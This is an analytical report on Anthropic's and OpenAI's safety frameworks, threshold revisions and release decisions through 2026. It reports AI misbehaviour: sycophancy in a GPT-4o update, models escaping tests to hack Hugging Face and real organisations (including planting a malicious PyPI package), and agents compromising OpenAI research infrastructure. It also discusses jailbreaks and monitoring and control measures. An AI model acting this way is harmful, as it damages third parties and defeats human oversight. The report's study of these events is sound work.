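| Changes to the framework | The chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust | The Safety Advisory Group recommends changes, and leadership decides | Anthropic: the officer could refuse to propose a change. OpenAI: no |

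Anthropic's rule on exceptions commits the company either to keep the safeguards described in its last Risk Report or to disclose noteworthy departures, generally in the next one. Executives can therefore relax a safeguard temporarily and explain it months later, without asking the board first.

### When a test gives no clear answer

A threshold works best when a test shows clearly whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic (2026) found that this rarely happens. In its February 2026 announcement of version 3.0, it wrote that its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that an amateur could make a weapon. The company supported a long trial in a working laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available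 by the time they finish.

Both companies have responded to some of these results by adding safeguards. Anthropic says it did so whenever it couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its coming Astra model. A safety team's doubt can therefore lead to safeguards even without proof of danger.

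It is unclear whether Anthropic would remain this cautious if safeguards cost much more. It wrote that it had introduced its current safeguards against weapons "at reasonable costs", but might not be able to do so at higher levels of capability. Its judgement about automated research was also harder to defend. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, which was close to what it would have had to do if the model had crossed the threshold.

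When the evidence is this unclear, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required the company to make a case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold, so an inconclusive test should have triggered stronger safeguards. Version 3.0 of the policy still recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety, but Anthropic no longer promises to meet that standard at every level if its competitors don't.

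### Changing the definition

A company can also stay within its rules by changing them before they apply. Anthropic's best-known case concerns AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections against misuse and theft for models that might help amateurs make chemical or biological weapons. On 14 May 2025, eight days before activating ASL-3, the company amended a footnote listing the potential thieves the security standard did not have to stop. The list had included only highly sophisticated insiders working for, or compromised by, a state. The amendment expanded it to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

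Anthropic's reason was that ASL-3 addressed the danger of large numbers of people using an unguarded model. They were more likely to get access through a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, than through a theft. Few employees could steal the model, so Anthropic thought excluding them barely affected the risk. This is plausible, but one successful thief could publish the model and give everyone access.

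*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) found that some companies' commitments had weakened without clear justification. It argues that outsiders need change logs and reasons to tell weakening from sensible adaptation. Anthropic provided both for the footnote. But because it lowered the requirement days before it had to comply, outsiders can't tell whether the company would have been ready under the old wording. The change also removed the rule that would have supported a safety researcher who wanted to hold the release until the company could guard against insiders.

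An earlier, smaller change followed a similar pattern. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. Its new policy extended the interval to six months. The company said the shorter deadline had forced teams to test often rather than thoroughly. A safety team may well have agreed, so the looser rule was not necessarily a concession to commercial interests.

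In 2026, Anthropic revised its automated-research threshold twice in four months. In April it clarified that "doubling the rate of progress" meant progress in AI's overall capabilities, not researchers' productivity. The difference is large. If a normal year brings the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing and efficiency, a year at double the rate brings two, which multiply to about 81-fold.

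The July revision addressed the case in which AI does much of the work but progress doesn't speed up. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, but AI systems doing research make up the difference. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace is little sign of that. A model could still cross the threshold by being able to replace the entire research staff. The company said the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

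This definition matters because crossing the threshold can trigger compulsory outside review and activates Anthropic's commitments about delaying development in light of what competitors do. The definition also concerns AI that improves AI. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as making this the core of the business plan, and as Anthropic warning that it would lose to its rivals without it. No public evidence shows that commercial staff influenced the revisions. On the day of the listing, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. Techkoll also reported that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, had criticised the company's race towards AI that can build itself.

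In April 2025, OpenAI went further than redefining a threshold and removed persuasion from the risks that its framework tracks. The first version had set levels for a model's ability to change people's beliefs, with a Critical level far beyond ordinary propaganda. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical review, accepts that society must deal with many effects of persuasive AI. But it argues that society could not cope with a model at the old Critical level, even with advance warning, and that a company should track such risks long before they become problems. After the change, a safety researcher who found that a model was unusually persuasive could still raise the matter, but could no longer point to a threshold in the framework.

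### Commitments that depend on competitors

The April 2025 framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards in a capability area if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capabilities in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done, publicly acknowledge the change and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

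OpenAI's reasoning is that once a dangerous system is widely available, safeguards on another model prevent less harm. The company presented the update as introducing "stronger requirements" for reducing severe risks. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), a news report, linked the clause to the growing pressure on AI companies to release models quickly, and noted that critics had already accused OpenAI of lowering its standards. The conditions prevent OpenAI from just copying a careless rival, but it is easy to be more protective than a company with almost no safeguards, so much depends on how leadership judges the overall risk.

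Anthropic started from a firmer position. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* quotes the company's 2023 announcement, which said the policy "implicitly requires" a temporary pause in training if the company's models outgrow its safety procedures. Anthropic never quite promised to stop in every case. Under the May 2025 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, if it couldn't introduce ASL-3 safeguards immediately, it had to reduce the risk to acceptable levels in the meantime. But its duty did not depend on what anyone else was doing.

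Version 3.0 removed that duty on 24 February 2026. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one that was as good or better. The company gave three reasons: its thresholds had proved ambiguous, American politics had turned towards competitiveness, and it might be unable to achieve the safeguards for more capable models alone. For the last, it cited the research institute RAND, which says security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will likely require government help.

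Anthropic also argued that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe. Developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". It therefore gave up the pledge because of a situation it expected, before the pledge had forced it into such a pause.

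The current policy replaces the general duty with narrower ones. Two of them can require a delay, but only for a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must delay until its own precautions are at least as good. Whatever its own models can do, Anthropic must also make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it could do so at similar cost, but this duty doesn't require a delay.

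These conditions leave out the most likely kind of race. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are within a few months of each other, and one competitor has poor safeguards. Anthropic has no clear lead and can't say that all its competitors are safe, so neither duty to delay applies. Its safety team might still persuade the executives to wait. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances, but that decision belongs to the executives and the board.

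Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change within Anthropic, thinks the old specific commitments were a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz points out that Karnofsky wasn't at the company when it made those commitments. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change before breaking the old rules. But he argues that people had relied on the promises when making important decisions, and that abandoning them makes it harder for anyone to trust Anthropic and for AI companies to coordinate.

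In a second post, Mowshowitz describes version 3.0 as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", since Anthropic can change it at any time. He quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says that if Anthropic failed to follow its own recommendations for the industry even while leading it, that would be a sign that voluntary self-governance had largely failed.

The best evidence for Karnofsky's approach is that softer goals can lead to safety work. Version 3.0 introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of targets on which Anthropic grades its own progress. One target was to build an internal system that found ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished this in October 2026, almost three months early. However,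 this was a research project, and completing it didn't require anyone to give up a release.

Anthropic wrote that its earlier, stricter policy had pushed it to develop better filters for dangerous content because it needed them to comply with ASL-3. A safety team has a much stronger case for the staff and computing power to build a safeguard when the company can't launch without it. Version 3.0 of the policy kept ASL-3 protections as a minimum, so Anthropic's safety team still has that case for existing safeguards, but it has a weaker case for those the company would need at the next level.

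### What Anthropic told investors and what Amodei promised

The question of slowing down without rivals came up again when Anthropic went public. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless its rivals did. He noted, as an exception, that the company would bring in embedded evaluators (outside testers with access similar to employees') without waiting for anyone else.

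On listing day, Amodei sounded much firmer. Hindustan Times quoted him as promising that Anthropic would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". He added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure."

The two positions can be compatible, because a company can refuse to slow the whole field by itself and still hold back a particular model that isn't ready. They conflict when making a model safe would take Anthropic much longer than its competitors are willing to wait. Amodei's statement commits the company to waiting, but the policy requires waiting only under the narrow conditions about competitors. Amodei also didn't say how much confidence would be enough, or who would decide if the safety team was less confident than he was.

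Eleven days later, Anthropic announced a six-week training delay and paused general releases of new advanced models (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This is some evidence that Amodei meant what he said, since he acted without waiting for the rest of the industry. In the accompanying essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that a halt to AI development was "infeasible and undesirable", but that the field needed to slow down enough to proceed safely. He described the training delay as proactive and not a response to a particular safety risk, so it doesn't look like the result of a threshold in the policy, and executives who can pause voluntarily can also decide when to resume.

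### How outsiders have graded the frameworks

Stelling and her colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI companies' risk management, graded twelve companies' frameworks in 2025. They based their 65 weighted criteria on established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it divides responsibility for them. The researchers scored each company on every criterion, quoting its framework and giving their reasons.

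Of the twelve companies, which included OpenAI, Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere, a Canadian AI company, scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, so the low scores are only partly due to criteria that no company has met yet.

The gap was widest in governance, the area that matters most to a safety team in a dispute. Combining the best existing governance practices would have earned 75%, while the median score was 20%. Anthropic scored 75% on having a dedicated executive risk officer because it had documented the Responsible Scaling Officer's role in detail. Three other companies got 25%, and the median was zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. The researchers also found that most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing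 development, and left it unclear who made the final decision or held a veto.

Stelling and colleagues measured what companies had written rather than what they did, and they acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. Their criterion for a risk officer, for example, rewards a company for describing the post well, but a safety team also needs to know whether the officer would refuse the chief executive. The comparison with nuclear power may also be harsh on a young industry, as the researchers partly concede, but a company has less excuse for lacking a practice that a direct competitor already has.

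Anthropic's 34% also predates version 3.0, so it doesn't measure the current policy. The regular Risk Reports and the Trust's new powers over outside review might raise the score for governance. The conditional commitments would probably lower the score elsewhere, because the study criticised companies for measuring their risks against competitors'. If every company does this, standards can fall across the industry even while each company follows its own framework.

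## Releases where the schedule prevailed over safety review

Stelling and her colleagues graded AI companies' written procedures. OpenAI's record from 2022 to 2026 shows how well such procedures work when a launch is near. Someone at the company skipped the review, left about a week for it, or heard the testers' doubts and released the model anyway. Executives seldom had to reject a safety team's recommendation outright. Anthropic has also disclosed lapses, but there is less evidence that a release date caused them.

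The remedy depends on why the schedule prevailed. If executives overruled a safety team that had recommended waiting, the team needs a veto or an ally who holds one. If executives gave the team too little time for its review, a veto is of little use because the team won't know whether to use it. If the team found a problem in time but the release rules didn't count it as a reason to stop, the rules have to change.

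OpenAI became a PBC only in October 2025, so most of these cases can't show how its present structure performs. They are still relevant to a company with a mission because OpenAI's nonprofit board previously owed its duty to the mission, which on paper is stricter than a PBC's balancing duty. If launch dates prevailed over safety review under that board, the balancing duty alone is unlikely to prevent the same outcome.

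### The Bing test in India

In 2022, Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, in its Bing search engine in India. The two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review such steps. Microsoft says the companies established the board's procedures in 2021 and agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model was first released or used in another product. The board reviewed GPT-4 but had not approved the test in India, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from reporter Keach Hagey's book about OpenAI.

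No deadline for the test is publicly known. Microsoft was preparing the chatbot it added to Bing in February 2023, so it had an obvious reason to want early users. Microsoft ran the test, and it's unclear who at OpenAI, if anyone, agreed to it.

Altman didn't tell OpenAI's nonprofit board about the test. In the winter of 2022, he told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

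Fortune (2023) described hostile chatbot replies that a user in India had reported in November 2022, though it isn't certain that the chatbot ran on GPT-4. Three months later, Bing's chatbot, calling itself Sydney, declared its love for a New York Times columnist and wrote that it wanted to escape. The GPT-4 test in India became one of the red flags that led OpenAI's board to dismiss Altman in 2023, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

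The claim that the release lacked the Deployment Safety Board's approval comes mainly from insiders, including former directors who had their own dismissal of Altman to justify. But it is specific enough that Microsoft or OpenAI could refute it with a document. By this account, the board was bypassed rather than overruled, and its right of review only works if someone submits the model to it.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, has since testified under oath about another attempt to avoid a review. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, reports that Altman told Murati the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the internal board that reviewed models before release. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, Murati answered "no". She now runs a competing company, but she could face a perjury charge for lying, so her testimony is stronger evidence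 than an anonymous complaint. A chief technology officer can also check such a claim with the lawyers, whereas part-time directors would first need a reason to doubt it.

Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot publicly in February 2023, although OpenAI had reportedly urged caution. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service* relays reports of the disagreement, so the evidence is second-hand. Still, once OpenAI has licensed a model to a partner, its safety staff may have no say over when the partner's customers get it.

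### One week to test GPT-4o

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) states that, under the version then in force, the company could deploy a model only if its risk rating after safeguards was "medium" or lower. The Safety Advisory Group also needed time to read the risk scorecard before making its recommendation.

Those leaders had set a May 2024 launch date. Two months after the launch, a Washington Post story, also published in the Sun Journal, reported that testers had compressed the evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. Fortune (2024) later put the testing time at nine days, also citing unnamed sources.

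Neither figure covers all the testing. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* describes more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages and tried successive versions of the model from early March to late June. Their testing ran for about ten weeks before the launch and six weeks after it. Some of the testing after launch may have concerned multimedia features, since OpenAI says it initially held a few of these back to continue its safety work. The disputed week was for the framework's evaluations of catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. Those evaluations had to wait until the model was nearly finished.

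The preparedness team had anticipated the problem. One of its representatives told the Post that in April he and the company's leaders, including Murati, had agreed that if the team found anything alarming in the tests, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team then held rehearsals, booked human evaluators in several cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results.

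Under the plan, executives could have acted on a warning from the safety team and still kept their launch date, so the testers would not have had to argue for a delay. But this only worked if the tests produced a clear warning within the week. An ambiguous result that needed another two weeks of study would have put the team back in conflict with the schedule, after the date had been fixed and the party arranged.

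OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May. Many employees had expected the model to pass its safety tests, and no public evidence suggests that it should have failed. The company didn't publish the system card until 8 August, so customers used the model for twelve weeks before they could read the test results.

The Post relied on three unnamed people for the complaints, but the company's side confirmed the central fact. The preparedness representative, also speaking anonymously, agreed that the evaluations had taken one week and that the timing had been "squeezed", but maintained that a week was enough. He added that the team had said afterwards, "Let's not do it again." Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, denied that OpenAI had cut corners, acknowledged that the launch had been stressful and said that the company would allow more time in future. The dispute is therefore about whether a week was enough.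 It probably was for a model that staff expected to pass, but a model closer to the limit would have needed more time.

### The update that felt "slightly off"

Almost a year later, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o even though some of its testers had noticed that something was wrong, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or the users' own good. As well as flattering people, the updated model encouraged impulsive decisions, fuelled anger and reinforced negative emotions.

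Before releasing an update, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and personality, and experienced staff talked to it in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". It also tested the model for unsafe answers and gave it to a small number of users to compare with the existing version. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI measured invented facts and deception more to track progress than to decide on launches. Its researchers' work on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process, and the company had no test specifically for sycophancy.

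The fault came from training, in which OpenAI has a model write responses, scores them, and adjusts the model to make higher-scoring responses more likely. For the April update, it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score, but people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial separately but together weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy.

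None of the staff who tried OpenAI's update explicitly reported sycophancy, though some were more worried about the model's tone and style, and some said its behaviour felt slightly off. The automated tests looked good and the trial users liked the model. OpenAI had to decide whether to withhold the update on the testers' impressions alone, and chose to launch. It has described no deadline that forced the choice. Evidence that customers liked the product outweighed the testers' concerns, and such evidence can be as powerful as a deadline.

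The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then treated users' approval as a sign that the training had worked. Such a trial was unlikely to expose a model that pleased people too much. Only the expert testers were likely to catch this fault, but OpenAI gave their opinion the least weight.

OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday, it could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A company can reasonably take more risk with a fault it can reverse this quickly, though it can't undo a decision that a user made on the model's advice. That risk would be much harder to defend for a model that might explain how to make a weapon, because users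 would still have the instructions after the company withdrew the model.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* argues that the evidence shows OpenAI released the update prematurely. OpenAI said the launch was "the wrong call" and promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if they were hard to measure and the user trials looked good. This is the right fix because testers, whose warning didn't count before this launch, can now cite a rule. But the people who approve launches still decide how serious a tester's impression has to be to block one.

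This is the best-documented of OpenAI's cases, since a company has little reason to invent its own mistake. OpenAI's account still leaves out who made the decision and how many testers had doubts. It also describes no review by the Safety and Security Committee, which had existed for almost a year. The committee may not have reviewed routine updates, although this one reached ChatGPT's users within two days.

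### From months to days

Two weeks before that update, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shortened its safety tests. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023, but by 2025 they were getting days, sometimes less than a week. One current tester called this "reckless" and thought OpenAI should be growing more cautious. The report attributed the cuts to competition with companies such as Google, Meta and xAI. The public accounts don't identify the executives who made them.

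The comparison with GPT-4 probably exaggerates the loss, because staff presumably had to invent many of their tests for that model and could reuse them on later ones. According to The Decoder, Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems at OpenAI, argued that automated testing had made the process more efficient and that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. His claim about efficiency is reasonable for tests in which a computer puts thousands of questions to a model and another program marks the answers. Automation helps less with work that depends on people, such as an expert's long conversation with the model or a trial in a biology laboratory.

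Two of the criticisms were about the quality of the tests as well as their length. OpenAI had once given GPT-4o extra training (fine-tuning) to see how well it could do a particular biological task. A determined criminal might do something similar, so a test without fine-tuning can understate the danger. In its safety report on o3-mini, a newer model, OpenAI mentioned the GPT-4o result but gave no fine-tuning results for its more recent models. The company replied that such work had no agreed standard, and that it followed best practice and documented its methods openly.

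The other criticism was that OpenAI tested "checkpoints", intermediate versions of a model that it kept developing. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI said that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released. That isn't fully reassuring, because even a small late change can matter. The faults in the sycophantic update, which came out later that month, seem to have come from small changes that looked harmless until OpenAI combined them. A dangerous ability would not necessarily emerge in the same way.

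The report drew on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Their accounts are enough to take the trend seriously, even without names. They don't establish that OpenAI missed a particular danger, since the sources described a growing risk and not an accident. The number of days spent on testing is also a crude measure of its quality. A safety team with good automated tests might learn more in a week than its predecessors did in a month, if it could ask for a second week when the results were unclear.

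### A warning before the Hugging Face attack

The clearest case of executives putting a release date ahead of a safety objection came at OpenAI, very probably after it had become a PBC. Two employees emailed top executives some months before the company's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. They worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible for OpenAI to release the models on time. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries a New York Times investigation, also reports that, according to the employees, the company introduced no further security protocols.

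Other staff told the Times that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions, while Altman was not closely involved. This suggests that such questions were usually handled well below the board, though it doesn't prove that Brockman or Stuckey answered the emails.

The charter requires directors to consider only the mission when they make safety decisions, but executives gave the reply about releasing models on time. Unless someone took the employees' warning to the directors or to the Foundation's committee, the strictest safety rule in the company's structure could not have affected that reply.

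The evidence for the warning is strong because the reporters saw the messages. The claim that nothing changed afterwards rests on the two employees, who were not authorised to speak publicly. It is also uncertain whether closer monitoring would have prevented the attack. Staff noticed suspicious activity beforehand but saw no need to stop the tests. Better monitoring might have revealed more of this activity, but someone would still have had to act on it.

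Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company took security concerns seriously, had internal channels for reporting them and acted immediately on flaws that outside researchers found. Several of those researchers told the Times that OpenAI had at first disregarded them. Pusateri conceded that the company recognised "a need to move faster" on security. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee and critic of the company, thought the problem was partly specific to OpenAI because its security was very bad and its training sloppy, though he didn't consider its competitors much better.

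### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic's models also escaped from tests in 2026. On 30 July, the company disclosed that three of them had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One model, Mythos 5, had placed a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python code, and the package ran on 15 systems. In September, Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

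A test of hacking ability should keep the model away from real targets, and Anthropic's didn't. But none of these public accounts links the mistakes to a launch or describes an executive refusing a safety researcher's request for more time. On this evidence, the problem was a failure of the safety process itself, not commercial staff overriding it. Such a failure can still distort a release decision. The Times reported that the escapes happened without the companies' knowledge, and executives can't take test results into account if they don't know about them.

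Anthropic's earlier disclosures were about its own policy. In 2024 it finished tests three days late, a minor breach, and responded by allowing itself more time between tests. In May 2025 it narrowed a security requirement eight days before it had to comply, which is closer to a case of the schedule prevailing over safety review. If Anthropic wasn't ready under the old wording, it could have delayed the release until it was.

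OpenAI has more known failures than Anthropic. The Times counted about a dozen incidents in which OpenAI's systems hacked or tried to breach other organisations, or misbehaved in less serious ways, and found that OpenAI had the most known cases. Part of this difference comes from the sources, though. Former OpenAI executives and directors testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit, and current and former staff have spoken to reporters for years. The Anthropic lapses described here came from the company's own disclosures, and a company is more likely to disclose a misconfigured test than an email in which an executive tells staff to hurry.

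## Releases and training runs that were restricted, paused or cancelled in 2025 and 2026

Between May 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic restricted, paused or cancelled several releases and training runs, at some cost to themselves. Most of these decisions followed a test result or an incident in which a model escaped from a test. The US government ordered one of them. Executives seem to have made most of the others, although OpenAI's announcements rarely identify who decided. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, after the model did badly in internal tests, is the best evidence that safety staff can stop a profitable release.

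### Two precautions in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with its ASL-3 protections against misuse and theft. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* says the company had not yet determined whether the model needed them. The company's policy at the time required the protections in cases of such doubt.

The team also had a head start because, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began work on the protections when its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't require them, expecting that a later model might. Executives could therefore accept the safeguards without accepting a long delay, though Anthropic had also just narrowed one of the security requirements.

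In July 2025, OpenAI postponed for the second time the release of a model with open weights, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Altman said the company needed more safety checks because it could never take the model back once it was out, Sostav reported. Safety may not have been the only reason, since Aidan Clark, a vice president of research, called the model phenomenal but said his team wanted more time to perfect it.

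OpenAI released the model in August, less than a month later. Since the model was free, the delay cost the company little revenue. OpenAI also could not have withdrawn the model if something went wrong, whereas it had withdrawn the sycophantic GPT-4o update within days.

### Anthropic's restricted models and the order from Washington

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview, presumably because of the model's hacking ability. In June it launched two more models. Claude Fable 5 was open to all users, but only partners in a programme called Glasswing could use Claude Mythos 5, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

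Under such an arrangement, the company gives up some customers but still earns money from the partners and from the model it sells to everyone. A safety team is therefore more likely to persuade executives to restrict a release than to cancel it, because the company gives up much less.

A US government export control directive forced Anthropic to withdraw both models within days of the launch. The company received the directive at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June. According to Anthropic's statement, quoted by Willison (2026), it barred all foreign nationals from using the two models, whether they were in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

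CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive did not demand a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. It probably had no quick way to sort its customers by nationality. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers to consider whether they now needed controls for doing so.

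The government's letter gave no details of its national security concern. According to WinBuzzer's *U.S. Order Forces Anthropic to Suspend Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak and disputed that verbal evidence of one justified recalling models already in commercial use. It looked for narrower controls in the meantime. According to the technology site 9to5Mac, it had released a successor, Fable 5.1, by 1 September, so customers had a Fable model again within twelve weeks.

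The episode is poor evidence of self-restraint, because Anthropic argued against the recall. It does show that an outside authority can act quickly, since the government took a model off the market in one evening. Anthropic's trustees would need four votes on the board before they could do the same.

Later that summer, Anthropic stopped some work on its own initiative. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs and found the three break-ins it disclosed in July. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, a company that helped run the tests, for leaving the test systems connected to the internet.

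Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It disclosed this on 31 August in the post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* and released Fable 5.1 the next day, so the pause delayed that launch only briefly, if at all. Halting the evaluations also deprived the safety team of a source of evidence about how well the models could hack.

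### OpenAI's summer pauses

In its first pause of the summer, OpenAI suspended a small group of employees' access to a model trained to work on hard problems for long periods. The model had failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had not caught. OpenAI used the failures to design new tests, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026.

On the same day, OpenAI shut down a service that it used for training, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure (Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* gives the date). This began its response to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives the fullest account. The company first stopped its most advanced models from running in its research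 clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this kind of training, a model tries many tasks and is rewarded for good results. The company held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, a delay of less than six weeks if the run had been due to start on 20 July. Customers noticed little, because OpenAI kept its products running. *Pacing our model development* stresses that the company had not paused all research or training.

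OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Outside experts estimated that investigating the attack took $4 million to $15 million worth of computing, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In the third quarter, OpenAI took in $15 million in revenue about every three hours. The engineers' time and the lost weeks of training must have cost far more, and competitors could have used those weeks to catch up.

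Monitoring may be the longest-lasting demand on OpenAI's resources. Automated monitors now check its advanced models whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or tests, which adds roughly 20% to the computing those models use. Before the attack, OpenAI monitored the runs it considered most dangerous but not every run that involved tools.

Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents* quotes Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of research, as saying that the company would meet higher safety standards "even when doing so affects the pace of our internal development". Two employees had asked executives for much the same thing some months before the attack.

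The August rules also gave safety staff something close to the power to stop training. If a monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm, and nobody has to persuade an executive first. But the safety team shares this power with the researchers who want the run to continue, and it covers training and testing but not the decision to release a model.

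### Releasing GPT-6 Astra with limits

While these pauses were under way, OpenAI separately concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it planned to release soon. It reached this conclusion on the evening of 6 August, after several days of tests. The next day, it announced the finding and paused all internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet its stricter security controls.

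Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that the delay might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber concerns. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay. OpenAI's framework required the stronger safeguards, so the written threshold worked as intended in this case. The company delayed the model after testers reported a doubt, without waiting for the doubt to be resolved.

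More tests had settled the question by 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on a public test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra did well again, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In another assessment, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer.

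OpenAI classed Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. In the same post, it said its safeguards reduced the risk enough for a release. It began rolling the model out two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning. OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more people who defend computer systems. It also warned ordinary users that its safety checks might interrupt legitimate work.

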